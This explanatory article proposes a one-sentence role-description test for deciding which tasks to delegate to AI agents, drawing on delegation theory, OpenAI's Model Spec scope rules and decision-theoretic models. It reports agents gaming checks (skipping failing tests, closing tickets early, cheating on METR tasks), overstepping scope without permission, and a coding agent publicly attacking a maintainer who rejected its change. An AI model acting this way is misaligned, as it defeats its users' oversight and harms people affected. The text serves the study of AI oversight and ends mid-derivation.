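# Plain-language describability as a test for which tasks to delegate to AI

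## What the test asks

Plain-language describability is a rule of thumb for deciding which tasks to delegate to artificial intelligence (AI). Under this rule, a person or organisation delegates a task only if someone can describe the AI's role in one honest sentence. The sentence should say what the AI does, to or for whom, what it may change without asking, and who decides and answers for the result. If nobody can write such a sentence honestly, people keep the task or redesign it. The test does not cover whether people want to delegate the task.

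The rule has no founding text or recognised inventor, but people in several fields have arrived at something like it. Engineers reach it through practice. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns teams against deploying AI agents without documented scope boundaries, because such agents behave unpredictably when a request falls outside their purpose. Security researchers come to it through the problem of permissions, and economists through the study of what goes wrong when one party acts for another. In AI safety, the closest relative is a book chapter by Tallinn and Ngo. *Automating Supervision of AI Delegates* describes a "delegate" that falls between a software tool, which offers a fixed set of functions, and a fully autonomous system, which pursues its own goals. The delegate acts only within the tasks a human has given it, and what counts as a given task depends on what the human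 has said. None of these sources sets out the one-sentence test itself, and no published experiment appears to try it directly, so the case for it rests on related evidence.

### Handing over authority

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to act, while someone remains answerable for the result. A person who types figures into a spreadsheet hands over arithmetic but no choices. Defra, the UK environment ministry, describes an AI agent in *Working with agents* as software that works through a task with tools and data and only limited human steering. Because the steering is limited, the agent makes choices its user never made. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) consider this unavoidable in *Babysitting AI Agents*, a study from Georgia Tech and Microsoft. Someone who tells an agent to fix a piece of code has not decided how to fix it. The agent interprets the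 request, plans the work, picks its actions and chooses how to report back, and at any of these stages it can do something the user did not intend.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes delegation from merely splitting up work because delegation also assigns responsibility and authority, and so involves accountability for outcomes. Sources differ on how much of this moves with the task. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) says that each act of delegation transfers accountability, along with goals, context and authority. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) treats authority and accountability separately. In its example, a user named Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and the permission lapses when the window closes. Alice's accountability for the agent falls under ownership, which the paper defines separately.

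The describability test requires the person who delegates a task to remain accountable for it. An AI cannot pay damages or lose its job, so if accountability passed to the AI along with the task, in effect no one would be accountable.

### Why the question is pressing in 2026

Agents now take on work too long for anyone to watch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which METR expects an agent to succeed with a given reliability. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results. Citing the updated figures, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such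 as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's earlier tasks, agents were typically several times faster than people when they succeeded. If that holds for longer tasks, a reviewer can receive several days' worth of decisions at once.

These figures come mostly from tasks that METR describes as self-contained and well-specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. METR adds that most jobs are nothing like that. Faisal relays a much lower estimate by the writer Ramez Naam, who used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the real-world horizon at an 80 percent success rate was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The updated METR tasks also included some that call for judgment, such as designing an AI evaluation that METR could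 use in its own research. METR's staff found none of the results good enough. So the same agent may be capable of a week's work on one task and unreliable on another that sounds no harder, and a delegator has to know which kind of task they are handing over.

Agents also ask for permission less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users to approve its actions. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a different default for most of its plans, and in October it extended the change to most Claude apps. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that an automated check now reviews each action, allows the safe ones and blocks the risky ones while Claude looks for another route. In Anthropic's own testing, this caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. The new default may well be safer, but a user who never sees a permission request has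 fewer occasions to notice what the agent is allowed to do, and so has more need to decide this beforehand.

### Four questions, three examples

Three invented cases show how to apply the test. A benefits office has a tool that "sorts benefit claims into two queues; a caseworker decides each one". A software team has a coding agent that "fixes the failing tests in this repository and opens a change for review". A repository stores a program's code, tests are small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and opening a change for review means proposing an edit that somebody must accept before it takes effect. A shop has an agent that "looks after our customers".

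| | Benefits tool | Coding agent | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the AI do? | Puts each claim in one of two queues | Edits code so that failing tests pass | Unclear |
| To or for whom? | Claimants, on the office's behalf | The team that owns the repository | The shop's customers |
| What may it change without asking? | The queue a claim sits in | Its own proposed version of the code | No answer |
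| Who decides and answers for the result? | The caseworker | A reviewer, whom the sentence does not name | No answer |

The customer agent fails, although its description is the shortest of the three and its writer may have been sincere. Under that description, the agent might only answer questions about deliveries, or it might also grant refunds or cut prices for people who complain. Tomašev and colleagues would call this open-ended delegation, in which the agent may break an objective down and choose its own sub-goals. The opposite is "atomic execution", in which the agent follows a strict specification for a narrow task. "Answers questions about delivery dates, changes no orders and passes everything else to the support manager, who answers for its replies" would pass, but it describes a smaller job, and the shop would have to remove the agent's access to refunds to make it true.

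The coding agent nearly passes the test. A reader can tell that the team's working code stays as it is until someone accepts the change, but not who will accept it. This hardly matters in a team of five people who routinely check one another's work. But if the reviewer is a second AI agent, the fourth question has no answer.

People tend to leave out the third answer, about what the AI may change, which is also the one a computer system can enforce. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which takes its idea of delegation from contract law, observes that limiting everything an agent might do is difficult, but limiting the resources it can reach is easier. Defra does this by letting its agents retrieve only the data that the signed-in user has permission to see. *Overlaying Governance* also lists forms of delegation that are easy to describe in a few plain words, including authority that holds only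 under a stated condition, authority that expires, and authority that the agent may pass on only a fixed number of times. For example, an instruction could express the last two as "until Friday" and "without handing the work to other agents."

### Two hurdles

A role description has to clear two hurdles: someone can write it, and it is true.

Failing the first part of the test usually means that the delegator has not decided what the AI is for, or that the job is several jobs under one name. Anyone can discover this before the AI has done anything. The second part concerns the AI's actual influence and access, which may differ from its official assignment. Careful drafting will not reveal any difference.

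An agent can depart from its role even when that role is easy to describe. Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and found 6,623 instances in which an agent had done delegated work in a way its user did not expect. One user wanted an agent only to recommend changes to a document, but it started rewriting sections. Another asked for failing tests to pass, and the agent set the system to skip them. A third measured an agent on how fast it resolved support tickets, and it marked tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed that anything worked. A delegator could have described each of these roles in a line. Work outside the scope of the task made up 7.5 percent of the instances, consequential steps without permission 4.2 percent, and departures from an assigned role 0.8 percent. These are shares of complaints from people who chose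 to post, so they don't show how often agents fail per task. A follow-up survey of 73 experienced users is more worrying for anyone who hopes to learn from experience whether a description is true, since the failures that participants rated most severe were also the ones they thought hardest to notice.

People can disagree about what even a plain phrase like "completes the task" means. eWeek reported in July 2026 that METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts that METR classed as cheating counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

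The way people use an agent can also make its description false, even when the agent behaves exactly as its makers intended. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, borrows a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, which is the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information and takes the initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can therefore acquire real authority while a manager still formally makes the decision. If the caseworkers in the benefits office are so short of time that they approve everything in the first queue unread, the tool decides those claims, and "a caseworker decides each one" is untrue, even though nobody has changed the software or lied. How often caseworkers depart from the tool's sorting would be one clue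 to whether this is happening.

### A role is not a procedure

The test does not require anyone to explain how the AI works inside. An image classifier, for example, is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label. Engineers build one by running many labelled pictures through a network of adjustable numbers, which a training algorithm tunes until the labels mostly come out right. The finished network may hold millions of these numbers, and nobody, including its builders, can write down the rule it uses to tell a dog from a fox. Its role is still easy to describe: "marks which of a family's photos show a dog; it deletes nothing, and the family can correct any label".

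A procedure can also be easy to describe when its role is unclear. A council might rank housing applicants with a short points formula, yet be unable to say whether its officers treat the ranking as advice or as the decision.

Tomašev and colleagues make a related distinction between black-box and white-box monitoring of an agent. In black-box monitoring the delegator sees only the inputs, outputs and direct consequences, while in white-box monitoring the delegator examines the agent's internal states and reasoning. Most of a role description covers things visible in black-box monitoring, so a delegator can write one even for a commercial model whose maker keeps its workings private. Asking the model to describe its own procedure is a poor substitute for examining its internals, because Tomašev and colleagues caution that the thoughts a model writes out do not always match its internal state.

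Role and procedure are hard to separate in one case. Suppose an office describes its tool as sorting claims by urgency, but the tool has learned to track the length of the form. "Sorts by urgency" is a false claim about the tool's role, but someone would have to test the tool on many forms or examine its workings to find that out. A delegator can avoid this problem by claiming less. "Sorts claims into two queues" stays true whatever the tool has learned, but claimants learn less from it about what is happening to them.

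### Oversight and contestability

Supporters of clear role descriptions can hope for two benefits, oversight and contestability, which help different people. Oversight is the ability of a responsible person to see what the AI does, recognise errors, and stop or correct them. Contestability is the ability of a person affected by a decision to challenge it and have it changed. A benefits office could have either without the other. A manager might sample both queues every morning while a claimant in the slower queue never learns that there are two, or the claimant might have a full right of appeal against a system that no one in the office monitors. Contestability barely arises for the coding agent, which makes no decisions about anyone outside the team.

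A good description should help both the manager and the claimant. A manager who does not know that the tool may only move claims between queues cannot recognise a closed claim as a breach, and a claimant who does not know that a caseworker decides will not know whom to complain to. But a description does not give the manager more time to check the queues or the claimant the power to have a decision reversed.

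## What one sentence settles and what it leaves open

A role description sorts everything the AI might do into allowed, forbidden or unclear. "Fixes the failing tests in this repository and opens a change for review" allows the coding agent to edit a function that returns the wrong date, but forbids putting that edit straight into the team's working code. It leaves unclear whether the agent may install a new software package to make a test pass, or rewrite a test that looks out of date. "Looks after our customers" leaves almost every action that anyone would worry about unclear.

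The writer of a sentence has trouble seeing what it leaves open, because they know what they meant. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. A delegator can find out how much a sentence settles only by asking people who did not write it.

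### Measuring how well a sentence sorts

A simple procedure is to show several readers only the sentence, then have each judge the same list of concrete actions as allowed or forbidden. It is better not to offer "unclear" as a third answer, because if every reader chose it for an action, they would count as agreeing perfectly even though the sentence didn't settle whether that action was allowed. Unclear actions can still be identified as the ones readers disagree on.

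*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) offers a model for the list, although the study used its own list to compare ways of supervising an agent. Participants followed one agent through a scripted day of 18 actions, from the morning inbox to an airport trip and the evening's remaining tasks. The day's goals required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them. Participants read a plain-language description of each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Both groups of actions included spending money, sending information and deleting things, so nobody could have separated them with a blanket rule such as "never spend".

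Raw agreement flatters a vague sentence, because two readers who are guessing will often give the same answer. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of possible pairs of readers that gave the same verdict on an action, averaged over all the actions on the list. The chance agreement is the square of the share of all verdicts that were "allowed" plus the square of the share that were "forbidden". If readers used the two answers equally often, chance agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is 1 if readers always agreed and 0 if they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

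Suppose five readers judge 20 actions for the coding agent, another five judge 20 actions for the customer agent, and both groups use the two answers equally often. Five readers form ten pairs, of which six agree when the readers split four to one and only four agree when they split three to two.

| | "Fixes the failing tests..." | "Looks after our customers" |
|---|---|---|
| All five readers agree | 15 actions | 5 actions |
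| Four to one | 5 actions | None |
| Three to two | None | 15 actions |
| Observed agreement | (15 × 1 + 5 × 0.6) / 20 = 0.90 | (5 × 1 + 15 × 0.4) / 20 = 0.55 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kappa | (0.90 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8 | (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.1 |

These invented figures show what the correction does. A kappa of 0.1 means that the readers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by guessing, although 55 percent agreement alone might suggest that they shared a partial rule.

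Kappa depends heavily on the list of actions. If 95 percent of all verdicts are "forbidden", chance agreement rises to about 0.905, and the same observed agreement of 0.90 gives a kappa slightly below zero. So the list should hold roughly as many actions inside the role as outside it, and kappa is better for comparing two drafts of one sentence on one list than for ranking different jobs. A list of easy cases would also make any sentence look good. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, saying that many examples in the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec have answers too obvious to help in the hard cases.

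Readers can also all agree and still be wrong. All five might assume that the coding agent may rewrite tests when the team lead would be appalled. The delegator should therefore sort the list too and compare answers with theirs. Some of the readers could be language models, though when researchers had models judge behaviour against written specifications, the models often disagreed with one another. The actions that readers disagree on are probably more useful than the score, since each one reveals a few words missing from the sentence, such as "changes no tests".

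### What an agent needs besides the sentence

A sentence that sorts actions well may still give too little detail to work from. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent divides a question among sub-agents that search in parallel. At first, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic concluded that each sub-agent needed an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries.

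None of those sub-agents did anything forbidden. The instruction would have been clear to readers as a limit, since it plainly allows searching the web and doesn't allow emailing a chip maker. But it failed as a brief, meaning the working instructions that tell an agent what a good result looks like. A delegator needs to supply both, but only the limit has to fit into a sentence. At the briefing stage, Tomašev and colleagues would also have delegators keep splitting a task until someone can check the result of each part.

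*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined prompts that leave out requirements their users care about. Language models guessed the missing requirements correctly 41.1 percent of the time, but the incomplete prompts were twice as likely to get worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 percent. Stating every requirement did not reliably help, because models follow long lists of requirements imperfectly and the requirements compete with one another. Prompts revised by a method that took account of individual requirements did better than prompts that stated everything, by 4.8 percent on average.

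Some requirements are also so obvious that nobody thinks to write them down, such as keeping a person's race the same when editing their headshot. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes the case of an Asian student at MIT who asked the image tool Playground AI to make her headshot look more professional. The tool lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes.

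A delegator therefore has to choose which gaps to close. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, the students gave the agent wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted it to ask before doing anything irreversible or visible to outsiders. When they regretted delegating, they objected more to unauthorised actions than to wrong answers. For users like these, leaving out a limit on what the agent may do is worse than leaving out a detail about how to do it.

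### OpenAI's scope of autonomy

The 2025 Model Spec tries to write such limits down in unusual detail, in a section on acting within an agreed scope of autonomy. OpenAI reasons that nobody wants to approve every step of a long task, so the assistant must sometimes fill in details alone. But the assistant and the user must share a clear understanding of which sub-goals it may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it has to pause for clarification or approval. Side effects here include the time and money spent and the data and access required.

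A product setting can change what the AI may do even when the words of the request stay the same. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has connected ChatGPT to a coding app, turned on an option to apply code automatically, and asked for a fix to a memory leak. The changes appear directly in the code editor. With the option off, the same request would presumably have produced only a proposal. A role description that ignores the setting will therefore be wrong in one of the two cases.

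For bigger tasks, the assistant can propose a scope for the user to approve, as a consulting firm does before starting work. OpenAI illustrates this with a business trip to London. The user writes four sentences of instructions, and the assistant replies with a short list and asks for corrections before booking anything.

| | What the user wrote | What the assistant proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-goals | Flights from San Francisco, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport, for 15 to 18 March | The same, assuming a preference for non-stop flights |
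| Money | Use the saved travel account | The same account, with a total budget of $4,000 |
| Time | No deadline for the bookings | All bookings within 24 hours |
| When to pause | Nowhere: "go ahead and book everything" | Before the first booking, for approval of the list |

The user's four sentences covered the hotel's neighbourhood but not how much the assistant could spend, so length is a poor guide to how much a description settles. A single sentence could include most of what the exchange added: "Books my London trip on my travel account for up to $4,000 by tomorrow, once I have approved the plan".

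OpenAI suggests storing each scope as a record that software can check. Its example fields are the allowed tools, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on particular tools, and free text for everything else. Every scope must also include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. The assistant may not hack, deceive, acquire resources, create sub-agents or modify itself unless the instructions explicitly authorise it. Any sub-agents must work under the same scope as the assistant that uses them.

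OpenAI's rules don't let the assistant go beyond its scope without asking, even when doing so seems to be in the user's interest. If the best itinerary for London costs $4,100 and that is over the limit, the assistant has to ask, even if it is sure the user would be delighted. But OpenAI also warns against drawing the scope so tightly that the user has to confirm trivial steps, because people who see too many requests learn to approve them without reading.

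The record specifies what the AI may change without asking much better than a role description does, because a program can enforce a maximum cost but can do little with "books my trip". But none of the suggested fields is for the person who answers for the result or the people the work affects. That hardly matters when a traveller books their own flight. In the benefits office it would be a serious omission, and somebody would have to add those details in the free text.

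### What changed in October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. The chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions, contained the scope rules in 2025 and is now part of that value. *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, compares the new text with the August 2026 edition. It reports changes to the rules around the scope rules but mentions none to the scope rules themselves, which is modest evidence that they remain.

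The biggest change concerns side effects. In 2025, the rule that the assistant should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, was at "root" level, where no user or developer could override it. It is now a user-level rule, which users can lift by explicitly saying so. According to 日本時事新聞, the new text requires explicit and specific permission for side effects that would burden the user far more than the request naturally implies, or harm other people beyond what social norms accept. Mowshowitz regrets the demotion, but he reports an assessment by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changed nothing in practice, given what users could already permit.

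For people writing role descriptions, the wording of the permission rule matters more than its level. "Looks after our customers" is neither explicit nor specific about refunds, so a model following the rule should not grant large ones. The delegator is responsible for being clear, as under the describability test.

OpenAI also added a root-level rule that its models must cooperate with legitimate oversight and obey orders to pause or stop. Mowshowitz notes a new instruction not to get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden step or taking it indirectly. Both rules fit the older scope rules well. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

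### Why no description covers every case

Economists and lawyers have long argued that no contract can provide for everything, because the parties cannot foresee every event and it would cost too much to write terms for all the events they can foresee. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) applies this to AI with the example of a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room. Its designers never thought about vases, so the robot knocks over one that stands in its way. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because law, custom and common sense supply terms that nobody wrote down.

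They also draw on an economic result that when an employer rewards only the parts of a job that are easy to measure, the worker neglects the rest. The support agent in the study by Mittal and colleagues closed tickets early because its user had measured it on speed, which fits this pattern. A short description may make this neglect worse if a delegator treats whatever fits in the sentence as the whole job.

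The vase problem now occurs with real agents. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes an autonomous coding agent that proposed a change to a software project. When the maintainer rejected the change because an AI had written it, the agent searched for information about him and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping. A role description like "fixes the failing tests and opens a change for review" contains nothing about blog posts either, yet any panel of readers would have put "attacks the reviewer in public" under forbidden. Kappa measures agreement among human readers, which depends partly on the background knowledge they bring to the sentence, so a high score doesn't prove that the agent shares their understanding.

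In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi raised a further difficulty: "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others without being able to explain how. If much of what people know about their work is like this, they cannot describe it however hard they try.

Much of this knowledge concerns procedure, which a role description leaves out. Polanyi's point matters more when the boundary of the role depends on a feel for cases, as in "removes abusive comments". The sorting exercise still works fairly well there, because readers only have to judge particular comments, not define abuse. Moderators from the same forum might agree on nearly every comment, in which case the sentence is a good rule for them. The delegator can check whether it is also a good rule for the agent by having the agent sort the same list.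 That would catch some misunderstandings, though an agent that sorts the list correctly may still act differently on the job.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs something like case law to fill the gaps. OpenAI still considers rules important as models improve, because it expects ambiguity to cause more serious problems when models act more independently. Since a model rarely knows a user's full situation, OpenAI argues, specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable, even if the model might have worked out the right course by itself with enough effort. But OpenAI doubts that explicit rules will ever capture everything important about a model's behaviour.

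By October the emphasis had moved further towards judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't address. The new Spec, as Mowshowitz quotes it, warns against obeying only literally, which makes a model useless in cases nobody foresaw, and against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which takes the decision away from them. OpenAI wants the model to point out what the person may have overlooked and then leave the choice to them.

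This seems right, but it gives a delegator little help in deciding how much to leave to the AI's judgment. There is little help elsewhere either. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds that developers have little independent guidance on writing model specs, and it lists eight open problems.

### Filling the gaps with a role's norms

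One proposal is to use an AI's social role to fill in what a one-sentence task description leaves out. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that each system should be aligned with standards suited to its role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those standards. They reject the common view that an AI should satisfy the preferences of its user or of humanity as a whole.

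If this works, a single noun can convey several norms at once. "Acts as a librarian for our members" implies that the AI helps people find what they ask for, doesn't pass on what they read, and doesn't push its own politics. Nobody has to list these norms, because librarians and readers worked them out long ago. OpenAI took a step in this direction in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that what the company means by care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

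A role noun helps only where people agree on the role's norms. Librarians have established norms, but "customer agent" is a new job without them, and a shop and its customers would probably push for different standards. Old norms can also depend on human limits. A librarian who remembers what a regular visitor likes to read is being attentive, but a system that remembers this about every member forever is keeping a surveillance file. Role nouns therefore need the same check as any other words in a description. If readers sort the list differently when they see "librarian", the description still leaves something unsettled.

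### Marking where judgment begins

The sentence describing a task doesn't have to decide every case, so the incompleteness objection doesn't defeat the describability test. Among economists who study incomplete contracts, the standard way to deal with gaps is to settle in advance who decides the cases the contract doesn't cover. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call this power "residual rights of control". Two firms that share a machine don't need to foresee every use for it if they know which of them decides about the uses they didn't foresee.

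A role description can do the same. Suppose the shop rewrites its sentence as "answers questions about deliveries and may offer up to £20 in credit when a complaint seems fair; the support manager reviews the offers every Friday". Readers would agree that a £15 credit is allowed and a £50 credit is not. They might disagree about which complaints are fair, but the shop has left that question open on purpose, capped the cost of a wrong answer, and named the person who will review it. With "looks after our customers", the manager would find out which decisions had been left to the agent only after something had gone wrong.

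An agent can also ask the delegator to decide before it acts. 日本時事新聞 describes an example from the new Model Spec in which a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks it to order a chocolate cake. OpenAI counts simply ordering the cake as a violation, because it ignores the earlier request, but a flat refusal is also a violation. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception or wants to wait a little before deciding.

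An agent can hand back a decision only if it notices that there is one, and the evidence that agents do this is discouraging. Among the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected, 276 concerned agents that took consequential steps without asking, and 81 concerned agents that asked when they should have carried on. Users may complain less about needless questions because these do less damage, so the true proportions are unknown. Still, an instruction such as "ask if unsure" relies on the agent recognising its own doubt, which failed to happen in many of those 276 cases. A limit that anyone can check, such as "ask before spending more than £20" or "ask before sending anything outside the company", relies on this much less.

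## Why a narrow role requires less trust

A shop that limits its agent to £20 in credit doesn't need to know whether the agent would be sensible with £500. More generally, a delegator has to trust an agent only with the decisions that its role contains. Philosophers who study when to defer to an expert have made this informal argument precise, as have economists who study how much freedom to give a biased subordinate. Both groups write about the set of decisions or actions that a delegator hands over, not about role descriptions, which may mark out that set well or badly.

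### Trusting an agent with everything

In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask how well aligned an AI must be before it makes sense to delegate to it. In their model, the answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the delegator's, and its "reach", meaning the problems and options it has access to. The delegator is unsure about all three. The delegator and the agent each choose the option with the highest expected value according to their own beliefs and values.

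The simplest case is an agent that shares the delegator's values and differs only in what it believes. A theorem that the philosopher Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 settles when she should be willing to hand over every possible decision to such an agent: exactly when she "totally trusts" it. Take any quantity X, such as tomorrow's sales, and any figure t. If she learns only that the agent expects X to be at least t, she must then expect X to be at least t herself:

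E[X | A(X) ≥ t] ≥ t, for every X and every t

Suppose the delegator thinks two states of the world, a and b, are equally likely. When a is true, the agent gives it an 80 percent chance, and when b is true, the agent gives it a 90 percent chance. The delegator can bet on either state, winning $1 if she is right and losing $1 if she is wrong. If she chooses the bet herself, she expects to gain nothing. The agent would bet on the true state in both cases, so delegating is worth $1. She can totally trust this agent, although it is never certain, because it always gives the true state a higher probability than she does.

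Few real agents earn that kind of trust on every subject, and the requirement is stricter when the agent's values may also differ from the delegator's. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a delegator should hand over every decision only if each kind of agent she thinks she might be dealing with would share any preference she would have between two actions after learning what that agent believes and wants. They describe this as near-perfect alignment.

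A single disagreement is enough to break the condition, as Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove in an extended version of the same paper. Suppose the shop suspects that its agent might be too lenient, and would refund a customer whom the shop would still refuse after learning how the agent thinks. We can then construct a decision in which that refund is at stake if the agent is too lenient, and nothing is at stake otherwise. The shop would do better to make this decision itself, so it shouldn't delegate everything.

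The proof assumes that someone can always construct such a decision, because the available actions can be combined in any way. This assumption does not hold for a narrow role. If the agent never decides refunds, its leniency about them costs the shop nothing.

### The rain bet

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a bet on the weather. A delegator thinks that rain tomorrow is as likely as not. Someone will offer her a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, but she doesn't yet know the price, x. The agent shares her values and will put the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 percent. She thinks its estimates are far too cautious. If it gives 60 percent, she believes rain is certain, and if it gives 40 percent, she believes it won't rain.

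| Price of the ticket | What the agent does | Expected gain if she delegates | Expected gain if she decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.40 | Always buys | 0.5 − x | 0.5 − x |
| $0.40 to $0.60 | Buys only when it will rain | 0.5 × (1 − x) | 0.5 − x or 0, whichever is larger |
| Above $0.60 | Never buys | 0 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than deciding alone, and it is better when the price is in the middle range. At $0.50, the agent earns her 25 cents on average, while she would break even alone. So she should leave the ticket to the agent whatever the price turns out to be.

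She and the agent still disagree about some tickets. If a ticket costs $0.90 and she learns that the agent's estimate is 60 percent, she will want to buy it because she is now sure of a ten-cent profit, but the agent will refuse. The disagreement does no harm within this role, because without the agent's estimate she would have refused the ticket too.

It does harm as soon as the role grows slightly. For example, the agent might also have to decide whether to buy a $0.90 ticket whose seller refunds the price whenever the agent's estimate is 40 percent. The delegator would buy it if she were deciding alone, because she would get her money back half the time and gain ten cents the other half, an average gain of five cents. The agent turns the ticket down whenever it would gain her ten cents, so delegating earns her nothing. She could give this agent the role "decides whether to buy ordinary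 rain tickets" without reservation, but not the role "decides which weather bets to make".

### An agent with different values

In the rain bet, the agent wants what the delegator wants, so the example shows only that a narrow role can tolerate different beliefs. Another example in the paper covers different values. Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal chances, or leave it shut and get nothing. Alone, she always opens it and expects to gain 2. Bob knows more because he sees one of the two amounts that are not in the box. But opening the box also gives him a private bonus of 4 or a private loss of 3, and Alice doesn't know which.

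If Bob had no private stake, his extra information would raise Alice's average gain to 2.33. His stake lowers that to 1.92, so she should decide for herself. If the worst outcome is −10 instead of −5, Alice can expect only 0.33 alone, since she still opens every box, but 1.08 with Bob. He is as misaligned as before, but his information is worth more when the bad outcome is worse, so she should delegate.

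The paper's general rule is that a delegator should hand over a class of decisions if the agent's expected mistakes total no more than her own. Mistakes include both the losses accepted and the gains passed up, weighted by how likely each decision is to arise. To apply the rule, she needs some idea of which decisions will arise. The shop could list most of those that come under "answers questions about delivery dates" and estimate how often its agent gets them wrong, but it could hardly begin to do this for "looks after our customers".

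### Reach

The rule becomes more complicated when an agent meets different decisions from the ones the delegator would have met. In another example from the paper, Alice comes across one of three boxes at random. One is worth 2 on average, one is worth nothing, and one is worth less than nothing, so she leaves it shut. Bob has the same beliefs and values as Alice, but he may also come across two boxes that she can't reach, worth 2.5 and 5. Her average gain is 0.67 and his is 1.9, so she would profit from delegating even if he charged a fee of 1.

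Herrmann and colleagues add that reach could in principle outweigh hostility. If Bob's worst option is better for Alice than her own best one, she gains by delegating to him even if he tries to hurt her. But reach can also make things much worse. An AI may have options that people lack, such as sophisticated manipulation, or get into situations that people wouldn't, such as high-stakes automated negotiations. A delegator might then be right to refuse even an agent whose judgment she trusts completely, because it would face much worse choices than she would.

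A description that names the task but not the available actions may therefore put few limits on what an agent can do. Suppose two agents both "deal with delivery complaints". One can look up a parcel, write a reply or pass the complaint to a manager. The other can also issue refunds, change delivery addresses and send instructions to couriers. The theorem about handing over every decision requires agreement about each pair of actions. The first agent's three actions make three pairs, the second agent's six make 15, and an agent with 20 tools would have 190. Counting different refund amounts or message recipients as separate actions would add more.

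The limits of a role depend more on what the AI may change without asking than on what task it does. An agent with more access than its task requires can make changes beyond that task, even if its role is described narrowly.

### The best limit for a biased agent

The economic model also gives the size of the limit. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the model to Bengt Holmström's work in 1977. In Holmström's problem, a delegator can't tell which action is right, while the agent can but has biased preferences. The delegator can't pay the agent to behave better and can only choose which actions to permit.

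Suppose the fair credit for a complaint to the shop is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £25. The agent can tell what is fair but always wants to give £5 more. In units of £25, the fair action θ is uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent's bias b is 0.2. If the agent takes action y, the shop's loss is (y − θ)² and the agent's is (y − θ − b)². Because the errors are squared, an error of £10 is four times as bad as an error of £5.

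If the shop fixes one credit for everybody, the best choice is the average, 1/2 or £12.50. Its expected loss is the variance of θ, 1/12 or about 0.083. If the shop sets no limit, the agent picks θ + b, so the loss is always b², or 0.040.

Now let the shop permit any action up to a cap c. The agent takes its favourite action, θ + b, as long as this is below the cap, which is the case when θ is below c − b. For any higher θ it takes c. The expected loss is

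L(c) = b²(c − b) + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] / 3

Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate

L′(c) = b² − (1 − c)²

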